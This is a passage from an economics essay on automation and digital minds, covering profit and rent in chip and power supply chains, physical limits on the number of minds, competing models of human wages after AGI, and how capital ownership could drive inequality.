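| Memory makers' operating profit | $12.70 |
| Memory makers' wages, equipment and materials | $3.20 |
| TSMC's operating profit | $3.60 |
| TSMC's plant and equipment | $1.30 |
| TSMC's wages | $0.70 |
| TSMC's materials, power and other purchases | $1.50 |
| Other components | $2.30 |

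Of the $100 price, $83 is profit. Even if the other $17 were all wages and robots did the work for free, the price would fall by only 17 per cent as long as the companies kept the same profit.

Some of this profit is ordinary interest on expensive factories. TSMC's plant and equipment were worth NT$3.7 trillion at the end of 2025. At 7 per cent, interest on that would be NT$258 billion, or 13 per cent of its operating profit. The rest rewards TSMC for taking risks, for its know-how and for having few rivals.

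### Electricity is mostly interest

A new American solar farm needs $40 to $98 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs, and a new combined-cycle gas plant needs $51 to $129. These are the investment bank Lazard's figures for 2026, as reported in *Renewables remain cheapest, but their LCOE is rising* (DiGangi, 2026).

Suppose a solar farm costs $1,200 per kilowatt to build, lasts 30 years and runs at a quarter of its capacity on average. With interest at 7 per cent and upkeep of $18 per kilowatt a year, its electricity costs about $52 per megawatt-hour. That consists of $26 in interest, $18 to repay the cost of construction and $8 for upkeep. If wages made up a fifth of the construction bill and half the upkeep, free labour would bring the price down to about $40. But if investors could earn 59 per cent a year by building factories instead, the original farm would have to charge about $330 to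 attract them.

Scarcity adds to these costs. Data centres typically pay about $83 per megawatt-hour, which also covers power lines, backup and sellers' profits. *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Rystad Energy, describes capital as abundant but forecasts that waits for grid connections, equipment and permits will keep more than half of the power capacity announced for data centres from materialising by 2035. Anyone who already owns a power station in the right place can charge well above cost.

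### What remains without wages

When robots and digital minds replace the people in a supply chain, companies pay for hardware and power instead of wages. That money goes to other automated companies, which use some of it to pay their own suppliers. All of it eventually becomes one of three kinds of income: interest, profit from a lack of competition, or rent.

| Stage | What remains without wages | What could reduce it |
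|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Profit from patents, software and secrets | Rival designs, expiry of patents |
| Memory and processors | Interest, profit from shortages and know-how | New plants, new competitors |
| Power | Interest, rent on good sites | Cheaper equipment, other sources of energy |
| Mining | Interest, rent on rich ore | Recycling, substitutes |
| Permission to build | Rent on the permit | A change in the law |

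Digital minds threaten the profit from design most directly. A rival that could run 10,000 digital chip engineers for the price of their compute could catch up with Nvidia much faster than one that had to recruit human engineers. But patents would still keep it from copying protected designs for up to twenty years. And if one company owned the best digital engineers, it might collect the profit instead.

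Shortages of compute should end as more chip factories are built. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, expect compute to earn very high returns at first, then the same returns as any other capital once enough of it exists, though they accept this could take a long time. TSMC is already building and equipping about 20 plants at once instead of its usual four or five, according to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压* ("TSMC's third-quarter profit beats expectations").

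SK hynix, by contrast, expects memory to stay scarce. 董 (2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* ("Demand is twice supply: the SK hynix earnings call") that customers want more than twice what the company can supply, and that its capacity is effectively sold out until 2029. Its managers argue that more factories don't automatically mean more memory, because each generation takes more processing. They may be right for a few years, but with an 80 per cent margin, the company has a strong incentive to tell investors that the shortage will last.

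With enough competition, the price of compute would fall until it covered only interest and rent. Interest would make up most of the price during a boom, when rates are high. As growth slowed, interest would fall and rent would make up a larger share.

### Ricardo's theory of rent

The economist David Ricardo explained in 1817 why some land earns more than other land. Farmers plant the most fertile fields first. As demand for grain grows, they also have to plant poorer fields, where the same work produces less. The price of grain must cover the cost of growing it on the worst field in use. Grain costs less to grow on better fields, so their owners can charge the difference as rent. High grain prices therefore cause high rents, not the reverse.

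Sites for solar power work the same way. Suppose electricity costs $30 per megawatt-hour to produce in a sunny desert, $40 on a plain and $50 in a cloudy valley. If the desert can meet all demand, the price is $30 and the desert's owner earns no rent. Once buyers also need power from the valley, the price rises to $50, and the desert's owner can charge $20 per megawatt-hour in rent. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year, so supplying it would earn the desert's owner about $142 million a year in rent.

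A cold river that cuts the same data centre's power use by 5 per cent, by making it easier to cool, is worth up to $18 million a year at that price. Grid access can be worth far more. At 2026 prices, a gigawatt of computing on a five-year lease brings in at least $1.2 billion a year more than it costs, so a developer could pay up to $3.6 billion to be connected three years sooner. The income from grid access would disappear once connections were easy to get, but a sunny site or a cold river would keep its advantage.

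Mineral deposits differ from sunlight because mining uses them up. An owner can sell copper now or keep it in the ground in the hope of a higher price. When investments return 59 per cent a year, a dollar received in ten years is worth about one cent today. Owners would have a strong reason to mine quickly, which would hold prices down early in a boom but use up the good ore sooner.

Governments can create rent by limiting the number of licences they issue. New York City did this with taxi licences, which sold for over $1 million each around 2014 but lost most of their value when ride-hailing apps arrived. If a country licensed only ten gigawatts of data centres, the licences would be valuable as long as the limit stayed in force, even with plenty of land, chips and power.

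### Why cheap hardware doesn't make everything cheap

Cheaper hardware makes more uses worth paying for. Suppose a digital mind earns $2,000 a year, and its hardware and power cost $500 before rent. An investor gains $1,500 a year by adding another. Investors will keep adding minds until competition pushes each mind's earnings down to $500 or until sites run out. If sites run out while a mind still earns $1,200, site owners can charge up to $700 a year in rent for each mind.

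*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* therefore expects the number of minds to grow, perhaps faster than exponentially, until some other constraint stops it. In Korinek and Suh's model, a fixed supply of minerals or other matter can slow growth and eventually stop it. Making one input cheap shifts the shortage to another, as happened with AI chip components between 2024 and 2025. Spending on them rose by $30 billion, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

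### A field that could feed one person or run forty minds

The clearest example of competition for a fixed resource is farmland. The numbers here are illustrative. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, or 2,000 square metres. A solar farm in a sunny place can produce an average of about 20 watts per square metre, counting nights and the gaps between panels:

$$2{,}000\ \text{m}^2 \times 20\ \text{W/m}^2 = 40\ \text{kW}$$

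The panels collect 40 kilowatts, which is 400 times the power in the person's food and enough for forty minds that use one kilowatt each. In cloudy Britain, where solar farms average closer to 5 watts per square metre, the plot would support ten minds.

American cropland rents for around $400 a hectare per year, so a farmer would pay about $80 a year for the 0.2-hectare plot. Forty minds could match that by paying $2 each. If each could afford $100 a year for land, they could offer $4,000, fifty times the farm rent. That would add just over one cent to each mind's cost per kilowatt-hour. But if farmers had to pay the same rent, the land needed to feed one person would cost almost four times the World Bank's poverty line.

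Solar developers can often outbid farmers for land already, but they need so little of it that most farm rents hardly change. Rents would rise generally only if developers wanted more land than they could get elsewhere.

General competition for land is a distant prospect because digital minds could run in deserts. They don't need fertile soil, and most of their work can be sent by cable. Solar farms across an area the size of the Sahara could produce about 180 terawatts, enough for 180 billion minds using one kilowatt each. Competition would begin much sooner for land near cities, where power lines already exist and signals arrive quickly.

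Other energy sources need even less land. A one-gigawatt nuclear plant on three square kilometres produces about 300 watts per square metre, fifteen times as much as the solar farm. Solar panels in space need no land, but someone has to launch them, and hardware in orbit needs large radiators to get rid of its heat.

Zoning could protect farmland by banning solar farms and data centres from it. This would keep food affordable, but landowners would have a strong motive to lobby against the ban if they could earn fifty times as much from minds. More efficient chips would not remove that motive, because if a mind used only 100 watts, the plot could support 400 of them, and together they might offer more for it.

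People could also produce food on less land. A few companies already feed hydrogen, made with electricity, to bacteria that turn it into protein. If such a process could turn a tenth of its electricity into a complete diet, feeding one person would take one kilowatt, or 50 square metres of solar farm. Nobody has made a complete diet this way at scale, but the possibility puts some limit on how far high land rents could raise food prices.

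### Two conditions called Malthusian

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until the food supply can support no more people. Writers on digital minds use his name for two situations. In one, competition between copies pushes pay down to the cost of running a copy. In the other, there are so many minds that they have used up the available land or energy.

Pay can fall to running cost even on a nearly empty planet, as it does for Hanson's contract lawyers. A mind there might earn $10,000 a year and spend $9,950 on hardware and power and $50 on its site. On a crowded planet, it might earn $6,000 and spend $1,000 on hardware and power and $5,000 on its site. It would have nothing left in either case, but on the crowded planet most of its pay would go to landowners instead of the people who finance chips and power stations.

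A chip that uses half the power makes each mind cheaper to run while land is plentiful. On a crowded planet it also makes room for twice as many minds, and competition among them may remove much of the benefit.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes wages falling to machine subsistence as natural resources become the limit. Wages can fall that far even without resource limits, and scarce resources don't necessarily make minds poor. A mind that owns its site pays no rent, and a law against further copying could keep wages above running cost.

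### How soon physical limits would matter

The table shows how much power different limits would allow, and how long it would take to reach them from today's average world electricity use of about 3.5 terawatts. It compares electricity use doubling every two years, roughly the pace of an automated economy without fossil fuels, with Rystad Energy's forecast that demand will almost double between 2025 and 2050.

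| Limit | Average power | One-kilowatt minds | Years, doubling every 2 | Years, doubling every 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms over an area the size of the Sahara | 180 TW | 180 billion | 11 | 140 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth as much as doubling carbon dioxide | 2,000 TW | 2 trillion | 18 | 230 |
| Solar farms on all land, at 20 W/m² | 3,000 TW | 3 trillion | 19 | 240 |

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. At 2,000 terawatts, this waste heat would eventually warm the Earth by about 3°C. Nuclear plants and power beamed from space would add all of this heat. Solar panels on the ground would add less, since the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

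More efficient chips would run more minds on the same power. In 2026 an operation takes about a trillionth of a joule. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, chips could become about 350,000 times more efficient before they reached this limit. If efficiency improved by 40 per cent a year, that would take 38 years. But a population that doubled every two years could use up the whole gain in 37 years. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use even less energy, though no one has built a practical one at scale.

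Moving into space would postpone the limits rather than remove them. The Sun's total output is 47 doublings above the world's present electricity use, so use that doubled every two years would reach it in less than a century. Minds could spread to other stars no faster than light, so the volume they could reach would grow at most with the cube of time, and steady doubling would eventually outrun that growth.

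The dispute over timing is mainly about how fast industry can grow before it reaches these limits. In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that output could double about every year even under heavy regulation. Rystad Energy forecasts an economy in which people still build power lines and officials still take years to approve them. Both could be right, because they describe different economies. If robots can take over construction and governments let them, digital minds could start to crowd the planet within a couple of decades. Until both happen, grid connections and building permits, rather than sunlight, will limit their numbers.

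## What human labour would earn

As long as chips and power are scarce, a person who does a job frees some of both for other uses. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) uses this saving to work out what people would earn if computers could do every kind of work. He concludes that average pay would be higher than before AI, even as labour's share of income shrank towards zero.

### Work done by people or by compute

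Restrepo divides the economy into kinds of work, such as reviewing contracts or repairing power lines. The amount of each kind that gets done is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where *L* is the human labour spent on it, *Q* is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of human labour. For work that no computer can do, α is infinite.

One of the model's two premises is that α eventually becomes finite for all work, which is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). Even with a finite α, replacing a person might take too much compute to be worthwhile. He argues that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch, and gives the example of an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour.

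The other premise is that compute grows without limit. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ today. Limits on power and heat prevent this growth from continuing for ever, but his results only require compute to become very large relative to the amount needed to replace everyone.

Restrepo then separates two kinds of work. *Bottleneck work* has to expand for output to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. The economy can keep growing without more *supplementary work*, whose price stays within bounds. He suggests this might include crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and academic economics.

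### Why people don't keep the bottleneck jobs

Ricardo showed that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Each can concentrate on the goods for which it gives up the least other production. This principle, comparative advantage, seems to suggest that people would keep some essential jobs at which they were relatively good.

Suppose people kept the job of maintaining power stations, and computers did everything else. If compute grew a thousandfold, the economy could make a thousand times as much of most things, but it would have no more maintenance than before. Power cuts would hold back other production, and extra maintenance would become so valuable that companies would use compute to do it. The same would happen with any work that growth depends on. If people had kept pottery instead, the economy could have grown without more pots, and companies might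 never have automated it.

This is consistent with Ricardo's principle. In his example of two countries and two goods, only one country has to specialise. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. Compute plays the role of the large country in Restrepo's economy.

### A wage equal to the compute it saves

Comparative advantage still determines which job a person does. Suppose an hour of computing time produces either ten contracts or ten meals, while a person produces one contract or four meals in an hour. The person should cook, because an hour of cooking saves 0.4 hours of computing time, while an hour of writing contracts saves only 0.1. If an hour of computing time is worth $10, no restaurant will pay the cook more than $4 an hour.

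Pay therefore depends on how much compute it takes to replace someone. The table applies the 2026 cost of owning hardware to a person who works 2,000 hours a year. It leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which would add to the value of manual work.

| Operations a second needed to replace the worker | Compute saved in a year |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹³ | $39 |
| 10¹⁵ | $1,900 |
| 10¹⁶ | $19,400 |
| 10¹⁷ | $194,000 |

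The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $1,095 a year, so given the uncertainty about compute, human pay could be anywhere from starvation wages to a very good salary. During a chip shortage, compute is worth more than it costs to own, and human pay would be higher too.

Supplementary work that people still do pays no better. If potters earned more than the cost of automating pottery, companies would automate it. According to Restrepo, some work isn't automated because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute.

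### The limit on labour's share

Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, output depends on the total of actual compute and the compute that people save. Labour's share of income can then be no larger than people's share of that total. If replacing each of eight billion people takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, replacing everyone takes 8 × 10²⁵, and

$$\text{labour share} \le \frac{8 \times 10^{25}}{Q + 8 \times 10^{25}}$$

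where *Q* is now all the compute in the economy.

| Total compute, operations a second | Multiple of human total | Labour's maximum share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 × 10²⁵ (Shiller's moderate estimate for 2050) | 0.4 | 71% |
| 1.8 × 10²⁶ (solar farms the size of the Sahara, 2026 chips) | 2.25 | 31% |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 10 | 9% (1/11) |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 1% |

A share of 1 per cent is therefore a long way off unless chips become much more efficient or replacing a person takes much less compute. If 10¹⁵ operations a second could replace a person, the limit in the first row would fall from 71 to 20 per cent.

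Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output falls. Suppose wages come to 60 out of an output of 100 before AI, and to 90 once compute does all the bottleneck work. With ten times the compute needed to replace every worker, output is 990 and labour's share is 9 per cent. With a hundred times as much, output is 9,090 and the share is 1 per cent. Workers earn 90 in both cases, 50 per cent more than before AI.

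Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that total pay should rise. In it, a representative 1 per cent of workers move to a zone without AI and go back to their old ways of working. They would produce as much per person as they did before AI. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, the move would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the workers must have been earning at least their old pay.

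This result is about the average, and some workers could still lose a great deal. Restrepo finds that when a shortage of compute limits automation, people move gradually between tasks and total wages rise smoothly. When the limit is what AI can do, pay can drop suddenly. A worker with the last skill that computers lack earns a large premium, then loses it as soon as AI can do the same work.

Restrepo also considers an economy in which compute does scientific research. Technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 30 per cent a year and β is 3, technology grows by 10 per cent a year. His formula implies that wages would also grow by 10 per cent but output would grow by 40 per cent, so labour's share of output would still approach zero.

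### What the thought experiment leaves out

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less certain that workers would gain. They point out that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Workers now earn more because machines do some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest.

Full automation could reduce wages to about a third of their present level. In the simulations by Korinek and Suh, the starting values imply a wage of about 1.40 units in today's economy. Under full automation, it falls to 0.50, exactly what workers would earn if they had no machines at all.

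The zone without AI has the same weakness, because its workers would need tractors, lathes and land, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs. He answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, so a worker who owns no land could be worse off.

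Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would be paid the value of what they add to output. If the owners of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, they might change the rules so that pay no longer matched that value.

They also criticise the premise of unlimited compute, because Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing without explaining who would pay for it. Quality-adjusted prices of ordinary processors fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. If hardware stopped improving, doubling compute would mean doubling spending on it, and many jobs might remain cheaper for people to do. Better software would help, since between 2014 and 2023 it improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. AI chips have also continued to improve much faster than those older processors,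 so the criticism supports a slow transition better than a permanent limit.

### Could pay fall below subsistence?

Hanson's growth model gives a much bleaker forecast, in which human pay falls as fast as computer prices. He noted that pay could drop below what a person needs to survive if machines need less. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what happens when the supply of workers grows faster than everything they work with.

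A simple version of the calculation uses

$$Y = L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is effective labour, which counts people and digital minds together. The wage is labour's marginal product, 0.7 × (*K*/*L*)<sup>0.3</sup>. It falls when each worker has less capital to work with. The table shows what happens to someone earning $60,000 if digital minds increase effective labour a thousandfold.

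| Capital | Output | Wage, compared with before | $60,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 126 times as large | 13% | $7,600 |
| 100 times as large | 501 times as large | 50% | $30,100 |
| 1,000 times as large | 1,000 times as large | 100% | $60,000 |

Labour's share of income is a poor guide to how well people live. In every row of the table, people do a thousandth of the work, so they receive 0.07 per cent of total income whether their pay collapses or holds steady.

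Capital could lag behind labour for some time. Barnett observes that the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. Binder's estimates for the build-up of automated industry suggest the lag would last years rather than decades. The first row of the table is therefore a better description of a temporary crisis than of a permanent state.

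Land is a more lasting problem, because investors cannot make more of it. Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages halve unless technology becomes twice as productive. If labour and capital doubled every year, that growth would take ten years, so technology would have to improve by about 7 per cent a year to keep wages from falling, compared with 1 per cent in Hanson's model.

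Millions of digital researchers might well achieve 7 per cent for a while. For this reason, Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI, but he doesn't expect technology to improve for ever. Even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once improvement slows, adding workers to the same land lowers pay.

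In a human economy, starvation eventually puts a floor under wages, because it shrinks the workforce and the remaining workers can demand more. Digital minds remove that floor because they can keep working for any wage that covers their running cost. Comparative advantage doesn't restore it. If the value of an hour of computing time falls from $10 to $1, the cook in the earlier example should still keep cooking, but the job then pays at most 40 cents an hour.

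Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, and the argument about the limits of technology has very little bearing on the next 20 years. He also separates wages from well-being, because people could live on dividends, benefits or charity.

Restrepo and Barnett disagree mainly about whether other inputs keep pace with labour. In Restrepo's model, compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, so each extra unit of compute adds as much to output as the last, and the labour it replaces keeps its value. Hanson and Barnett include other inputs that can run short. Restrepo's assumption may be close to the truth for the first few doublings of an automated economy, but it becomes less plausible as good land and energy sites fill up.

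The price of food and housing matters as much as the wage. All these models measure pay in units of general output, most of which is not food. In the example of competition for farmland, the land needed to feed one person came to cost $4,000 a year, so someone earning $3,000 could starve even if their pay had not fallen. If robots and cheap power instead cut the price of food and housing by 90 per cent, $7,600 would buy as much of them as $76,000 does now.

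### Paying for a human being

People might keep earning well if customers wanted workers who were human. Hanson suggests that being served by a real person could carry status. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch for their struggle and achievement. A robot that ran faster than any sprinter wouldn't replace the Olympic final. Thompson and colleagues also note that richer people spend more of their income on healthcare, entertainment and education, where a human presence may matter most.

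In Hanson's model, such jobs could keep human wages from falling. With his exponent of 0.05 for these jobs, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, but human wages rise with output. His numbers imply growth of about 31 per cent a year, or nearly 30 per cent per person.

Workers might still earn less for a few years. At first, most people would compete with machines, and their pay would halve every two years. Demand for human-only services would start at a fifth of the old demand for labour and grow with the economy. On these figures, wages would fall to roughly 40 per cent of their old level after two and a half years, then recover fully about three years later.

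The recovery depends on customers continuing to spend a steady share of their income on human work. Restrepo's example of the therapist is a reason to doubt this. A parent might like a human doctor but would probably choose an AI that was much better at saving the child. Sport and live music look safer, though they may employ relatively few people. Thompson and colleagues add that people whose basic needs are met may want work for its own sake. That would keep more people working, but it could also hold down their pay.

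Governments could reserve jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society chooses to keep human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. They expect some of these protections to weaken. If AI judges were shown to be fairer than human judges, a defendant would have a good argument for being tried by one.

Protecting wages by slowing automation also becomes expensive. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that would make wages grow fastest in an economy that could otherwise automate everything within 20 years. For the first 14 years, the government hardly needs to intervene. After that, it holds automation back, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually grows to almost everything the economy could have produced.

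### A race between automation and investment

In Korinek and Suh's main model, wages can rise for a long time and then fall quickly. Automation raises pay at first, because machines make the whole economy more productive while people concentrate on the tasks that remain. As those tasks run out, too many people compete for them and pay falls. Investment puts upward pressure on wages by adding machines for people to work alongside.

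In one example, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. Wages rise until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent, well before automation is complete. Decades of rising pay would therefore be weak evidence that the next stage of automation was safe for workers.

They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
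|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of remaining tasks each year | Keep rising as output grows by 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

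After the collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18 per cent a year, but wages stay flat. In the last scenario, wages recover because investment catches up and people still have tasks that machines can't do.

Adding a fixed resource such as minerals to the model worsens the outlook for wages. If a tenth of income goes to the resource's owners, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce by year 25. Automating research, by contrast, can make wages grow ever faster. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter, with fixed resources eventually limiting growth, but their model doesn't combine them, so it can't be used to estimate how long wages might keep rising.

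### The scenarios for 2030

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, through an institute run by the AI company Anthropic. The scenarios are meant for comparing assumptions, not for prediction, and the economists attach no probabilities to them. Peter McCrory, one of the economists, called them "not predetermined" in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

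In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls to 45 per cent, but output is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, so total labour income is still 0.5 per cent higher. Income from capital is 81 per cent higher.

Within that total, a large share of earnings shifts from cognitive workers to others. Pay in cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, is 11.5 per cent lower than it would be without AI, and nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Pay in all other jobs is 34 per cent higher. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explains that faster design and permitting could lead to more building projects, and so more demand for construction workers.

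Even the unchanged total depends on how readily investors supply more capital. Korinek and colleagues varied this assumption in the extreme scenario. The last column of the table is the product of their figures for output and labour's share.

| Supply of capital | Output | Average wage | Labour share | Total labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to expand | +21% | −9% | 41% | about −17% |
| Central assumption | +32% | +10% | 45% | roughly unchanged |
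| Expands freely at today's return | +43% | +30% | 49% | about +17% |

The same advance in AI could therefore cut or raise total labour income by about a sixth. The thousandfold example showed the same race between labour and capital on a much larger scale.

The model also leaves out what happens when people who have lost their jobs stop spending. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can afford to buy it. A severe fall in spending could push unemployment higher than in the scenario.

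The biggest obstacle to using these results as a guide to the long run is that the model assumes AI affects only cognitive work. It allows for no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Electricians and nurses do well in the model because office workers lose their jobs while AI does not replace manual workers. If robots could do those jobs too, displaced workers would have no better-paid work to move into, and the rise in manual pay could disappear, as Restrepo describes for the last skills that AI acquires.

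In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) used the model's published code to extend the scenarios to ten years. He found that workers as a group would need compensation only in the modest scenario, where output grows least. He also expects moving between occupations to get easier over a decade, because a retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing instead of accounting. These are good reasons not to assume that a falling labour share makes workers poorer. But the longer run also extends the model's assumption that machines make no rapid progress in manual work, which is much harder to believe for 2036 than for 2030.

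## Who owns the hardware and how wealth would be distributed

Supply and demand set the price of a digital mind's work, but they don't determine who receives the money. A person who loses her wage can still live well if she owns some of the machines that replaced her.

### One mind's earnings under three arrangements

A mind that reviews contracts might earn $12,000 a year and run on one kilowatt of equipment, which cost $38,000 in 2026. Power and upkeep cost $900 a year. Anyone who finances the equipment at 7 per cent needs another $7,600 a year, with $2,660 for interest and $4,940 to recover the original $38,000 before the equipment wears out.

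| Per year | Owned by a firm | Self-owning, with a loan | Self-owning, hardware paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from clients | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Power and upkeep | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Interest | $2,660 to investors | $2,660 to the lender | – |
| Repayment or savings for new equipment | $4,940 | $4,940 | $4,940 |
| **Left over** | **$3,500 for the firm** | **$3,500 for the mind** | **$6,160 for the mind** |
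| Left over if competition cuts fees to $8,500 | $0 | $0 | $2,660 for the mind |

While the fee is $12,000, a law that let the mind own itself would transfer $3,500 a year from the firm to the mind. Once competition has cut the fee to $8,500, the law would transfer nothing, and the mind with a loan earns just enough to keep running. By the time it has repaid the loan, it needs new equipment and has to borrow again.

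The mind with paid-off hardware still has $2,660, but this income comes from owning the hardware, not from legal work. A human who owned the same equipment could make the same amount by renting it out. The debt-free mind is also much safer. If fees fell to $8,000, it would still have $2,160 left, while the mind with a loan would be $500 short and might lose its chips to the lender.

### Growing rich while wages collapse

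Hanson argued that humans could grow rich on a fixed share of capital even as their wages collapsed. In his growth model, output grows at 45 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which multiplies it by about 90 in ten years. Income from capital rises with it. Someone who earns $60,000 from work and $2,000 from investments would, ten years later, earn less than $2,000 from work but about $180,000 from investments if she still owned the same fraction of all capital.

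To keep that fraction, she has to reinvest as large a share of her returns as other owners do. Total capital grows because owners reinvest, so anyone who spends all her returns soon owns a tiny share. If other owners reinvest 90 per cent, she has only about $18,000 of her returns left to spend. Together with her wage, that is a third of what she used to earn. It would take her another two or three years to get back to $60,000, and after that she would quickly become very rich.

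She also needs assets before the transition starts. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent hold no shares. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or energy, and most of its value comes from an ageing building or from being close to other people's jobs. The price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be useful for solar panels.

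Finally, she keeps her assets only if courts and governments still recognise her title to them after the transition. *Keeping capital is the challenge* adds that investments hold their value only as long as investors can get reliable information about what they own. An investor who can't tell a sound company from a fraudulent one may lose her share even if her legal title is upheld.

### Why inequality might stop correcting itself

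Trammell, an economist now at Epoch AI, and Patel, a podcast host, argue in their December 2025 essay that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments intervened. They take the mechanism from the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that the gap between the rich and everyone else tends to widen because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As the rich accumulated capital, there weren't enough workers to use it, so capital became less valuable and labour more valuable. If owners double the amount of capital and the return on each unit falls by 60 per cent, their total income drops by a fifth and workers gain. If the return falls by only 20 per cent, owners' income rises by 60 per cent. Economists say the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one in the first case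 and above one in the second. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies puts the elasticity for the American economy firmly below one, and in rich countries capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

Their argument about the future needs several premises. One is that robots and digital minds become good enough substitutes for people that labour no longer limits production. Korinek similarly argues in slides from 2026 that land was the bottleneck before industrialisation and labour has been the bottleneck since, but that with AI, industry can reproduce both labour and capital. Another premise is that returns then stop falling as capital accumulates, because robots supply the labour that each new factory needs.

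They also assume that the rich will keep saving a larger share of their income than others do and earning higher returns on their savings, as they have in the past. Big investors can afford better managers and buy into private companies that small investors can't. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 per cent now.

The last premise is that nothing resets the process. Wars and spendthrift heirs have broken up many fortunes. Such interruptions might be rarer in a more stable world where AI managers run family trusts according to fixed instructions.

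Trammell and Patel suggest that if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The American figure is now 0.42, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If saving or returns were unequal, inequality would never settle. Poor countries would also struggle to catch up with rich ones, because they have been doing so by importing machinery for low-paid workers to operate, and that method stops working when the machinery can run without them.

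### Two owners over twenty years

A small example shows how much depends on the rate of return. A saver and a spender start with equal wealth. The saver reinvests 90 per cent of all returns and the spender 50 per cent. If returns arrive and compound continuously at rate *r*, the saver's share of their joint wealth after *t* years is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.9-0.5)\,r\,t}}$$

After 20 years, the saver has 60 per cent of the total at a 5 per cent return and 92 per cent at a 30 per cent return (88 per cent if returns compound once a year). The same habits that produce a modest gap in today's economy would produce a much larger one in a boom.

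At a 30 per cent return, the spender's wealth still grows twentyfold in 20 years, and the spender consumes more than the saver for the first 13. At 5 per cent, the saver would need 80 years to overtake the spender's consumption. A difference in returns has a smaller effect than this difference in saving. If both reinvested 90 per cent, but one earned 33 per cent and the other 30, the luckier one would have 63 per cent of their combined wealth after 20 years.

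The saver's heirs might spend the fortune. Trammell and Patel point out that in an automated economy, a family that did this could never recover, since its members couldn't earn the money back by working. Wealth would pass to families that hadn't yet spent theirs, which would change who is rich without making the distribution more equal.

Dividing an estate among heirs matters most when returns are low. Suppose that after 30 years the saver leaves everything to three children and the spender leaves everything to one. At a 5 per cent return, each of the saver's children inherits about 40 per cent less than the spender's child, but at 30 per cent each inherits twelve times as much as the spender's child.

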